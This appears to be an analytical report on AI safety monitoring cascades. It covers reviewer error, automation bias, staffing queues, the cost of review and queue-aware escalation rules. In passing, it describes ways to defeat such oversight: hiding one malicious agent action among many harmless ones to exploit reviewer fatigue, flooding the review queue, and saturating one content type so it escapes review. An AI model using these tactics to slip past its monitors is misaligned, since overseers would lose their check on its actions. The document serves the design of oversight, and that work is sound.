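A report that gives a first-stage false-alarm rate should also say what happens to flagged cases. If Anthropic's probe had refused every request it flagged, it would have refused 55,000 in a million. Because the system escalates those requests, it refuses only about 500, and the rest just need some extra computing. Designers can therefore let the first stage flag far more benign cases than users would tolerate as refusals, to catch more harmful ones. The first stage of auto mode has an 8.5% false-alarm rate, which would be far too high for a monitor that blocked actions by itself, but the full cascade blocks only 0.4% of benign actions.

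## Escalating to human reviewers

Many cascades end with human reviewers because even the last monitor may abstain. Escalation passes the decision to a reviewer, who may still clear a harmful exchange or block a harmless one.

### The miss rate when reviewers err

The formula for a cascade of two monitors also works for a monitor backed by people:

system miss rate = r + h × m.

As before, r is the share of harmful cases that the monitor releases and h is the share it escalates, but m is now the share of escalated harmful cases that reviewers wrongly clear. Unlike a second monitor, reviewers might get worse merely because more cases arrive, so m can depend on how many cases the first monitor sends them and how many of those are harmful.

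Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the harmful exchanges they read, so m is 10%. B's queue is about ten times as long as A's, and the last column shows what happens if this lowers its reviewers' catch rate to 70%:

| Harmful exchanges released each day | A, reviewers catch 90% | B, reviewers catch 90% | B, reviewers catch 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the monitor | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| By reviewers | 40 | 90 | 270 |
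| By the whole system | 140 | 95 | 275 |
| System miss rate | 14% | 9.5% | 27.5% |

B's system is safer than A's if their reviewers are equally good, but it releases nearly twice as many harmful exchanges if B's reviewers catch only 70%. B's coverage, selective risk and risk-coverage curve are identical in both cases, so measuring the monitor alone would not reveal the difference. If A's reviewers catch 90%, B's reviewers must catch at least 85% for B's system to be as safe.

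Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly block 1% of the benign exchanges they read, they add about 200 false alarms a day to A's own 100, and about 2,000 to B's own 10.

Even a 70% catch rate may be optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. At a 30% catch rate, A's system would release 380 harmful exchanges a day and B's would release 635.

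Reviewers may not realise how much they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The reviewers ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

### Rare harm and long queues

B's reviewers have more to read, and a smaller share of it is harmful, about 1 in 223 exchanges compared with 1 in 51 in A's queue. People tend to miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises experiments in which people looked at fewer objects in each image and became less willing to report a target when only about 2% of images contained one, instead of 50%.

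*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students learned to recognise cancerous white blood cells. On average, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when 10% of the images showed them, and a smaller share when half the images did.

Adding more reviewers did not help at that prevalence. If three reviewers each catch a harmful case with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is 0.972 for p = 0.9, but only 0.484 for p = 0.489, the students' catch rate, so a majority of three students would do slightly worse than one. Epping and colleagues also found that the miss rate in the students' answers rose as more votes were combined.

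They then ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images. A third of the images users saw had known answers, and users got feedback on these. Raising the cancerous share of this third from 20% to 50% reduced misses on the unlabelled images but increased false alarms.

Asking for probabilities also helped. With feedback at 20%, combining nine yes-or-no answers per image missed 28% of cancerous cells. When Epping and colleagues averaged nine probability estimates instead, and used the known images to correct for people's tendency to guess too low, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at only about 3%. A review team could copy this method, although nine opinions per case would be expensive.

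Other attempts to fix the problem have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments that tested seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms.

The evidence from security work is less clear. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 participants judged whether simulated login alerts could be attacks. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The second group took about 40% longer. It caught 69% of real attacks on average, compared with 78% for the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test was weak because each person in the second group saw only seven real attacks.

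The study also reports that average precision, the share of alerts people passed on that were real attacks, fell from 0.80 to 0.42. Most of this drop is due to the second group seeing fewer attacks. If that group had caught attacks and passed on false alerts at the same rates as the first, its precision would have been about 0.39. The study also cites an earlier experiment on phishing emails in which detection dropped only when 99% of the emails were harmless. Benign exchanges make up 98.0% of A's queue and 99.6% of B's.

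### Fatigue

Fatigue is a separate problem from rarity, and the best evidence on it is reassuring. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 specialists who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. About 1% of the women had cancer detected at screening or within the next three years. The specialists' ability to detect cancer did not change as they read 200 women's mammograms without a long break.

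Their average time per woman also fell from 74 to 55 seconds, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. The order of the mammograms doesn't explain this, because in part of the study two specialists read the same batch in opposite orders and both showed the pattern.

The reviewers in this study were experts who chose their own pace and breaks, and cancers were equally rare throughout. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that detection must fall after an hour of review, but it doesn't show that reviewers would handle B's queue as well as A's. A similar study in Norway, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite, did find a small drop in detected cancers, about 5% over the first 100 cases.

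Users who see many confirmation prompts start approving an AI agent's actions without reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have warned a US government consultation about this approval fatigue. Users also have a reason to approve, because they want the agent to finish its task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) therefore recommends that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its output.

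The warnings are plausible, but they are not based on measurements. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, likewise relies on analysts' own reports for its claim that many false alarms lead to worse decisions. It proposes measuring fatigue as the fall in an analyst's accuracy since the start of a shift. The share of harmful cases that reviewers catch would be more informative than accuracy, since a reviewer who cleared all of B's queue without reading it would be 99.6% accurate.

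### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict may accept it without question. This tendency, called automation bias, matters most for escalated cases because the monitor is more likely to be wrong about them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items that an AI model had passed to people because its confidence was low. The model was wrong on 76. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items the model had got right, but made no significant difference on items it had got wrong, where 61% of people adopted its suggestion.

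Showing reviewers a model's explanation can make them less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a model's judgement with its evidence and reasoning were less accurate than unassisted raters when the model was wrong.

An alternative is to hide the monitor's verdict from the reviewer. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested this with data from wildlife conservation. People's accuracy improved significantly when they knew that the AI had deferred to them but could not see its prediction.

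*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) found a less favourable result in medicine. The researchers asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment. Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. In those six, 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that the researchers had picked out as potentially harmful.

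The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, so the AI abstained far more accurately than a real system could. These are the results for the predictions they picked out:

| Clinicians' treatment decisions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
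| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap from 62% was not statistically significant. It also removed the increase in unneeded treatments. But clinicians still failed to give 42% of needed treatments, significantly more than the 31% without AI.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the lack of an AI prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it. The predictions still on screen may also have drawn clinicians' attention away from the conditions without one. A safety monitor could cause the same problem if it gave a verdict on fraud but abstained on weapons, since the reviewer might then concentrate on fraud. If reviewers' miss rate rose by 11 percentage points, as the clinicians' did, A's system would release 44 more harmful exchanges a day and B's would release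 99 more.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may have contributed. The clinicians were also treating written cases in an online survey. In an exploratory analysis, the share of needed treatments that clinicians did not give rose by 13 percentage points among those who had never used such a tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, although the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

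On this evidence, the safest design is to tell reviewers that the monitor abstained, hide its tentative classification, and record their own verdict before showing them anything more. The message should also include a warning that such a case may well be harmful. A warning may not be enough, though, because the clinicians had to confirm that they understood what deferral meant before they could continue.

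When an agent's record runs to hundreds of steps, reviewers need help finding the relevant ones, so hiding everything is impractical. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Designers should therefore test whether a new review screen increases the share of harm caught, as well as whether reviewers like it.

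### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers' verdicts often serve as the true labels for judging a monitor, so their mistakes limit what anyone can measure. If a monitor is right with probability a, the label is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, then for a yes-or-no question

measured accuracy = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b).

If a reviewer's labels are 90% accurate, a perfect monitor scored against them would appear to be 90% accurate, and one that is really 95% accurate would score 86%. A monitor that made exactly the same mistakes as the reviewer would score 100%.

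When harm is rare, even a small labelling error can distort the count of harmful cases. If B's reviewers catch 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly block 1% of benign ones, they will block about 2,800 exchanges a day, of which only 810 are harmful. An operator who treated their verdicts as correct would count three times as many harmful exchanges in B's queue as there are.

Disagreement between reviewers gives some indication of how reliable the labels are. A common measure is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

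κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, calculated a kappa of 0.52 for three simulated reviewers who sorted 125 actions by coding agents into safe, needing approval, or blocked. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. The share of risky actions was therefore 30% by the pragmatic reviewer's labels and 64% by the cautious reviewer's.

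The reviewers were language models instructed to play different characters, and Turan chose mostly difficult actions. The kappa of 0.52 therefore partly reflects how differently Turan wrote the instructions, and an operator can't use it to estimate how often real reviewers would disagree. It does illustrate why a report should include who supplied the labels and how tolerant of risk they were. When reviewers disagree because the policy is ambiguous, more votes would only show which reading is more popular.

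High agreement between reviewers can also be misleading. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked AI-made video advertisements with help from AI judges that flagged possible faults. The reviewers accepted 75% of the findings about how the product looked, but labels from people who hadn't seen the findings supported only 46%. Some of the difference may be real faults that people overlooked without help. But seeing the findings also made the reviewers' verdicts more alike, so part of their agreement came from the judges' influence. Operators should measure agreement on verdicts that reviewers give before they see the monitor's output or each other's verdicts.

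### Testing the monitor and its reviewers together

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, present a framework called READY that evaluates an AI agent, the rule for escalating its work and the people who review it as a single system. Let c be coverage, a the share of automatically accepted results that are right, and a_h the share of escalated cases that reviewers resolve correctly. Then

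system reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × a_h.

For a safety monitor, it makes sense to apply this calculation to harmful cases alone. Monitor A decides 60% of them and gets five in six of those right. If reviewers catch 90% of the rest, the overall share caught is 0.6 × 0.833 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86, which matches the 14% miss rate in the table above.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a scan. They used half the questions to choose the confidence threshold that met a reliability target with the least human review. They then fixed the threshold and checked on the other half that a 95% lower bound on reliability still met the target.

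Two agents with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of human review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 had to escalate 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

However, no clinician reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of them correctly, regardless of agent or threshold. When they lowered this rate to 80%, the average share of cases that needed review across all agents and targets rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. They acknowledge that reviewers' success may vary with the threshold, since different thresholds escalate different cases. A fixed rate would leave out this variation, which is what reverses the order of A and B.

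READY makes the assumption easier to check by reporting the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still meet its target. This rate was 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4, and 89.0% for a smaller model, GPT-5.6-Luna, which would have failed if reviewers had been only slightly worse than assumed. By the same calculation, A's reviewers must catch at least 87.5% of the harm they see, and B's at least 83.9%, to keep the system's miss rate at or below 15%.

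The framework also distinguishes escalation from an answer of "indeterminate". The agents could answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", one for missing data and one for medically ambiguous cases. An indeterminate answer was correct for 20% of the questions. An agent that correctly reports that the record lacks the necessary data has answered the question, and a reviewer with the same record would reach the same conclusion. The system escalates any answer, including an indeterminate one, that it rates as too unreliable to accept.

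Contrary to what Chatrath and colleagues expected, sending every indeterminate answer to a reviewer did not waste effort. That policy escalated 48.9% of cases on average, compared with 53.0% for the policy based on confidence alone. Indeterminate answers were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for definite ones, so the type of answer helped predict errors. A monitor should therefore record "cannot tell" separately from "escalated", but an operator can still treat "cannot tell" as one reason to escalate.

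### Does more review make a system safer?

Supporters of more review argue that a person should look at any case the monitor might get wrong. If reviewers catch even half of the harmful exchanges the monitor would have released, the system stops harm it would otherwise have missed. The mammogram study supports this argument because it shows that experts can read long series of mostly normal cases without a drop in their detection rate.

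Critics reply that each additional case uses up attention that other cases need. Microsoft took this side in the same US consultation, arguing that systems should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions. Turan built a model of the argument, in which a reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further one until reliability reaches 20%. Turan applied this to the 125 agent actions and looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

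| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse than escalating about two thirds of the actions. But Turan states that the fatigue curve was assumed, not measured in people. Even with C at 50, the simulated reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five after 90 reviews, whereas the mammogram specialists showed no decline after 200. The model shows that more review can make a system less safe if reviewers tire this quickly. It gives no evidence that they do, so its optimal escalation rate of 64% to 72% should not guide anyone's thresholds.

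Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. With C at 25 and a monitor that escalates 88% of harmless actions, 50 harmless actions got the malicious one past the reviewer 40% of the time. When the monitor escalated only 26% of harmless actions, the attack did not succeed until the attacker had sent about 100. Escalating fewer harmless actions works as a defence only if the monitor still escalates the malicious one.

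The two sides often overlook where the extra escalations come from. B escalates 500 more harmful exchanges than A because it releases 95 fewer and blocks 405 fewer. Sending the 95 to reviewers makes the system safer, but sending the 405 can only increase misses, because A would have blocked them without a reviewer.

An operator could avoid much of this loss by combining B's cautious release threshold with A's blocking threshold. If A and B were the same monitor at two settings, the combined version would release 5 harmful exchanges, block 500 and escalate 495. The combined system would be safer than A's if its reviewers caught more than about 73% of the harmful exchanges they saw, whereas B's reviewers would need to catch more than 85%. With reviewers who catch 70%, it would release about 154 harmful exchanges a day, compared with B's 275, but it would also wrongly block about 90 more benign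 exchanges a day than B.

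## Staffing the review queue

Reviewers can catch harm only in the cases they reach, so choosing an escalation rate also means choosing how many people to employ. Monitor A escalates only 2% of traffic, but reviewing those cases promptly would take about 275 employees, and reviewing Monitor B's would take about 2,450.

### From an escalation rate to a payroll

Suppose a review takes three minutes on average and cases arrive at the same average rate day and night. A sends reviewers 20,380 / 24 = 849 cases an hour, which is 849 × 3 / 60 = 42.5 hours of work every hour, enough to keep 42.5 reviewers constantly busy. Queueing theorists call this the offered load.

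With exactly that much capacity, the queue would grow without limit over the long run, because cases arrive irregularly. Some reviewers sit idle in quiet spells, and nobody can use that lost time later. When a queue forms in a busy spell, the team has no spare capacity to clear it.

Even 43 posts, each staffed around the clock, would be risky. About nine cases in ten would have to wait, for five and a half minutes on average. That may be tolerable, but if one reviewer were absent, the other 42 could handle only 20,160 cases a day and the backlog would grow by 220 a day. *QED (QD, ED) Queues*, a set of lecture notes from the Israeli university Technion, warns that such a thin margin makes a queue very sensitive to losing one person.

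The usual remedy is square-root staffing:

posts = R + β × √R

R is the offered load and β sets how much waiting the operator accepts. The square root appears because, if cases arrive independently, the number in progress varies around R with a standard deviation of about √R. In a large team, about half the cases wait when β is 0.5, 22% when it is 1 and 2% when it is 2. *Refining Square-Root Safety Staffing by Expanding Erlang C* gives theoretical support for using the rule in moderate-sized systems too, which matters for a team as small as A's.

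With β at 1, A needs 42.5 + 6.5 = 49 posts. Among the cases that wait, the average wait is 3 / (49 − 42.5) = 0.46 minutes, or about 28 seconds. An employee might spend 30 hours a week reviewing after breaks, training and leave, so staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 168 / 30 = 5.6 employees.

| Staffing step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated cases per hour | 849 | 8,363 |
| Offered load | 42.5 | 418 |
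| Margin, with β at 1 | 6.5 | 20.4 |
| Posts | 49 | about 440 |
| Employees | about 275 | some 2,450 |
| Share of time at the post spent reviewing | 87% | 95% |

The right β depends on how much an hour's delay to one case costs relative to an hour of a reviewer's time. By Technion's approximation, β should be about 1 when the delay costs 1.3 times as much as the reviewer's time. If the delay costs five times as much, A needs about 52 posts.

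Review time matters far more. If each of A's cases were a long record of an agent's work that took 15 minutes to review, A's queue would need 227 posts and about 1,270 employees.

Software that helps reviewers can shorten the average review and still lengthen the wait. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows this with a model in which the AI's mistakes sometimes come back as rework, so most tasks take less time but a few take much more. For example, suppose a single reviewer receives 12 cases an hour at random. If every review takes three minutes, the average wait is 2.25 minutes. If nine in ten reviews take one minute and the tenth takes 20, the average review falls to 2.9 minutes, but the average wait rises to 9.7 minutes because every case behind a long one has to wait for it to finish. Large teams are affected less because the other reviewers can keep working. The model also implies that AI help can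 relieve an overloaded team only if it reduces total human time, including rework.

### Surges

If traffic rises by 20%, A escalates 24,456 cases a day. Each post handles 480 a day, so 49 posts handle at most 23,520 and the backlog grows by about 940 cases a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a fixed cap on reviewers' hours spent on AI output, uses Little's law to calculate the expected wait as the backlog divided by the number of cases the team completes per unit of time. After a week of the surge, A's backlog would be about 6,550 cases and a new case would wait nearly seven hours. The team would then need about two days of normal traffic to catch up.

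B would fare much worse under the same 20% surge. Large teams need proportionally less spare capacity to handle random variation, so B's 440 posts can absorb a rise in cases of only 5%, compared with 15% for A's 49. The surge would add about 30,000 cases a day to B's backlog, and after a week a new case would wait about a day.

An attacker could cause such a surge deliberately, adding 20% to A's queue with about 4,100 borderline requests a day, or only 0.4% of the service's traffic.

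Ordinary traffic also varies more than the square-root rule assumes. In *Staffing under Taylor's Law*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2023) analyzed ten-minute counts of calls to New York City's 311 line on 96 weekdays. The variance of the counts grew in proportion to the mean raised to the power 1.21, whereas it would equal the mean if calls arrived independently. Their staffing formula therefore replaces √R with R raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, about 0.6 for the 311 data. With β still at 1, this would give A about 52 posts and B about 457. Both figures are rough, because the exponent and β depend on the operator's own traffic.

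The calculation also assumes that traffic is constant throughout the day. If A's traffic peaked at 50% above its average, the load at that hour would be 63.7 and A would need 72 posts, with fewer at night. Total payroll might change little, but a team of 49 spread evenly over the day would fall behind every afternoon.

An operator can hire outside reviewers for the overflow instead of employing enough people for the worst week. *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (2014) studies this arrangement, combining square-root staffing with a rule that sends customers to an outside firm when the queue gets too crowded. For A, the overflow in a 20% surge is only about two posts' work. But the outside reviewers would have to know the policy already, and their catch rate might differ from the regular team's.

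### What fills the queue

The number of harmful exchanges barely affects how many reviewers A needs, because only about 2% of its queue is harmful. If that number doubled, the queue would grow by about 380 cases a day, which is less than one post's work. If A escalated 1% of benign exchanges rather than 2%, the queue would shrink to 10,390 cases a day and about 26 posts would be enough.

A long queue is therefore poor evidence that a service faces a lot of harm. For the same reason, improving a monitor on ordinary traffic can reduce the review team's workload more than improving it on attacks. Operators should plan staffing from their own users' traffic, since benchmarks tend to overstate how often ordinary requests need review.

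### What happens while a case waits

A system can let an escalated exchange go ahead before review or hold it until review is done, and a delay in review causes different harm in each case.

If the exchange goes ahead, any harm can happen before a reviewer sees it. After A's week-long surge, about 130 of the exchanges waiting for review would be harmful, and all of them would already have gone ahead. A reviewer who reaches one seven hours later can close the account or delete a post, but can't take back instructions that someone has already read. Suppose A's reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful exchanges they see, but half of those have already caused their harm. Reviewers would then prevent only 45% of the escalated harm, and 320 harmful exchanges a day would succeed, rather than the 140 a report would show if it counted late catches as prevented harm.

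Holding exchanges for review protects against harm but also makes users with benign exchanges wait. In the same backlog, about 6,400 of the held exchanges would be benign. Some users would give up, and others would resubmit, which would lengthen the queue further.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait for review with how long the action stays reversible. If the wait is longer, escalation doesn't work as a safeguard, even when the queue is stable. *SARC* requires the system to refuse the action when nobody can review it in time. During A's surge, refusing the overflow would turn away about 920 benign exchanges a day, compared with about 300 that A and its reviewers wrongly block on a normal day. Releasing the overflow would let through about 18 more harmful exchanges a day. The better choice depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a refusal,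 and the operator should decide before the surge begins.

### When a review is worth its price

Suppose a case has probability p of being harmful, a miss costs M, a review costs c, and reviewers catch a share s of harmful cases. Assume for now that reviewers are perfectly specific, meaning that they never block a benign case. The expected losses are:

- release: p × M
- escalate: c + p × (1 − s) × M

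Escalating is cheaper when

p > c / (s × M).

If a review costs $2 and reviewers catch 90% of the harmful cases they see, the threshold is $2 / (0.9 × $1,000) = 0.22% when a miss costs $1,000, and 0.022% when it costs $10,000. If reviewers catch only 70%, the threshold for a $1,000 miss rises to 0.29%.

These thresholds apply to actual probabilities in live traffic, which a monitor's scores may not match. For example, a monitor's scores may be accurate on a test set that is half harmful, while only one in 1,000 live cases is harmful. If harmful and benign cases each look the same in live traffic as in the test set, a score of 0.69 corresponds to a live probability of 0.22%, and a score of 0.18 to 0.022%. An operator who escalated every case with a raw score above 0.0022 would send far too many to review.

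A queue can be worth reviewing on average even if the last cases added to it are not. In B's queue, 0.45% of cases are harmful, which is above the 0.22% threshold. But suppose A and B are the same monitor at two settings. B then escalates 179,825 exchanges that A releases, of which 95, or 0.053%, are harmful. Reviewing them would cost about $360,000 a day and stop about 86 harmful exchanges, at roughly $4,200 each. B's more cautious release threshold is therefore worth the money if a miss costs $10,000, but not if it costs $1,000.

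Reviewers' mistakes matter even more at the top of the escalation band, where the alternative is to block. If wrongly blocking a benign case costs F, blocking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and escalating is cheaper only when

p < (F − c) / (F + (1 − s) × M).

With the losses from the first section (100 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review), a perfect reviewer should see every case with a probability of harm between 0.5% and 50%. If the reviewer misses one harmful case in ten, the upper limit falls to 4.5%. Above that, the expected loss from clearing harmful cases outweighs the benefit of rescuing benign ones. By the same formula, a review is never worth buying if it costs more than wrongly blocking a benign case, so a $2 review isn't worthwhile if a needless refusal costs the operator less than $2.

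### Measured savings

Bachar and colleagues tested whether a better confidence score would lower these costs in content moderation. They trained a small model to predict whether a language model's verdict was correct, using signals in its output called LLM Performance Predictors. These include the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence and whether it answered "inconclusive". They set the cost of a mistake at the business expected to be lost when customers leave, and the cost of a review at about 64% of that.

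On OpenAI's moderation set, with GPT-4o-mini as the moderator, the best simple confidence score escalated 331 of about 900 test items at a reported cost of $132. The trained predictor escalated 148 at a reported cost of $38. On a set of short videos, the predictor reduced the cost from $37 to $22 for the same model, but it did not improve on the simple score for two open models, Qwen3-14B and an 11-billion-parameter Llama.

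The dollar savings are probably overstated because the published cost formula counts the benefit of catching a mistake twice. It adds the cost of a mistake for each one the system accepts and also subtracts that cost for each one a reviewer catches. The figures imply that a review costs about $0.54, so the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80, more than twice the reported total. Without the double counting, the totals are roughly $120 for the trained predictor, $220 for the simple score and $127 for accepting every verdict.

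By these estimates, the predictor is much better than the simple score but hardly cheaper than never escalating, as the break-even rule would suggest. When a review costs 64% as much as a mistake, even a perfect reviewer saves money only on verdicts that are more than 64% likely to be wrong. For safety monitors that look for serious harms, escalation can be worthwhile at much lower error probabilities, because a $2 review costs 0.2% as much as a $1,000 miss.

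In their benchmark, Singh and colleagues turn the question round and ask how much a review may cost before escalation stops paying:

break-even review cost = (error losses without escalation − error losses with escalation) / escalation rate

A version of class-wise conformal prediction that takes losses into account had an average loss of 0.313 per case when the loss for a review was set at half that for a false alarm. This was 39% less than the 0.510 for a threshold that was tuned to the same losses but never escalated. The reduction ranged from 14% on credit-card defaults to 65% on truck failures. The method still reduced the loss when reviewers made mistakes, as long as their error rate stayed below 18%.

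As the loss for a miss rose from 5 to 50, the reported break-even cost of a review rose from 0.82 to 4.35. The increase makes sense, but a review is not worth 4.35 to an operator, because blocking an escalated case adds a loss of at most 1, the loss for a false alarm. The break-even figure is so high because the tuned threshold did worse than blocking every case that the conformal method escalated. Anyone using this formula should include blocking all escalated cases in the comparison.

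### When the team cannot grow

The calculations so far assume that an operator can always buy another review for $2. Over a few days or weeks, the team is usually fixed, so reviewing an extra case takes time away from another. Suppose A's reviewers are fully occupied and the least suspicious case they have time for is 1% likely to be harmful. If a miss costs $1,000 and reviewers catch 90% of the harmful cases they see, reviewing that case prevents an expected loss of $9. A new case should replace it only if reviewing the new case would prevent a larger expected loss, so a review effectively costs $9 and the threshold rises from 0.22% to 1%.

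Economists call this a shadow price. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, worked out how it should change with conditions. In their model, tasks arrive at random, each with a risk score, and the system either automates a task or sends it to a limited team of experts. The automated part switches between reliable and degraded states. They prove that the best escalation threshold rises as the backlog grows and falls when the automated part becomes less reliable. These two adjustments conflict when new kinds of traffic both confuse the monitor and fill the queue. Beyond certain combined levels of traffic and unreliability, no threshold can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely.

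These are mathematical results that assume experts never err and the system can detect when it has become unreliable. Leong's tests of shift detectors suggest that the second assumption is optimistic for safety monitors.

Singh and colleagues suggest that an operator with a limited team raise α, the allowed error rate of the conformal guarantee, until the escalation rate fits. This keeps the queue stable but permits a higher miss rate, so the operator must also change the published guarantee. If reviewers can handle only half of the usual queue during a holiday, for example, the guarantee for that week is weaker. *SARC* argues more generally that nobody can set an escalation rule independently of the staffing behind it.

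### Escalation rules that watch the queue

Most moderation systems use fixed thresholds, which send the same cases to review whether ten others are waiting or ten thousand. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied a rule that takes the queue into account. In their model of a social platform, software makes three decisions about posts:

- whether to keep or remove each new post for now
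- whether to send it to human review
- which waiting post the reviewers should see next.

The software has data on a post's type and how harmful posts of that type tend to be, but only a reviewer can determine how harmful the post itself is. The number of reviewers changes over time. Each post attracts views for a limited period, called its lifetime, and the software's provisional decision stands until a reviewer reaches the post.

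Sending no posts to review and sending all of them both fail in a simple case where one post arrives in every period and reviewers can finish one every two periods on average. If the software sends none, every post carries the full expected loss from an automated decision. Reviewing half of the posts promptly would halve the total loss. If the software sends every post, the queue grows until most posts reach the end of their lifetime unread, and over a long run the total loss is at least two thirds of what it would be with no review. Fixed thresholds can do just as badly, because in the worst case every new post falls on the same side of them and the software again sends all or none.

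Lykouris and Weng's rule, called BACID, sends a post to review only if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q,

where r is the expected loss per period from leaving the decision to the software, ℓ is the post's lifetime and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. This β is unrelated to the one in the staffing formula. It equals 1/√(K × ℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime. With four types and lifetimes of 400 periods, β is 0.025. The rule then sends a post with an expected loss of 1 per period as long as no more than ten of its type are waiting, and a post with half that loss as long as no more than five are.

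They measure regret, which is how much the average loss per period exceeds that of an idealised system with the same number of reviewers and no waiting. Regret can grow in proportion to the longest lifetime under the two extreme policies, but at most with its square root under BACID, so lifetimes 100 times as long raise BACID's bound about tenfold. The researchers also prove that no fixed rule in a broad class can improve on the square root in general.

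In a simulation of 500,000 periods, the review team repeatedly alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for the next 1,000. On average, it could handle about 63% of the posts. BACID's regret stayed close to zero, while five policies that ignored the queue did much worse. One of the five adjusted which types of posts it sent to review as staffing and arrivals changed, so BACID's advantage came specifically from accounting for the backlog.

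The model assumes that reviewers are always right and that a post does the same harm in every period of its life. The second assumption fits a popular post better than a chatbot's reply, which may do all its harm in the first minute. An attacker who knew the rule might also submit so much of one type of content that the software stopped sending it to review.

Lykouris and Weng also found that the software learns nothing about types of post that nobody reviews, because reviewers' verdicts are its only source of new labels. Better staffing alone would not solve this. In one of their examples, 95% of videos are harmful but the software starts with no labelled videos. A longer queue of text posts always takes priority, so reviewers never see a video and the software keeps every video on the platform. Their solution is to send a post to the front of the queue when the software can't yet determine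 whether its type is harmful on average, with at most one such post waiting at a time.

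## Auditing unreviewed cases and writing the report

A platform can't measure how many harmful videos it misses among those its reviewers never see. In deployment, labels exist mostly for cases that someone has reviewed, which Lykouris and Weng call selective sampling. Monitor A's reviewers read the 20,380 exchanges it escalates each day, and the operator could easily have someone check its 600 blocks as well. Even if all those labels were right, the operator would know of only 900 harmful exchanges. Monitor A flagged all of them, so its measured miss rate would be zero, but its true miss rate is 10% because another 100 harmful exchanges are among the 979,020 releases that nobody has read.

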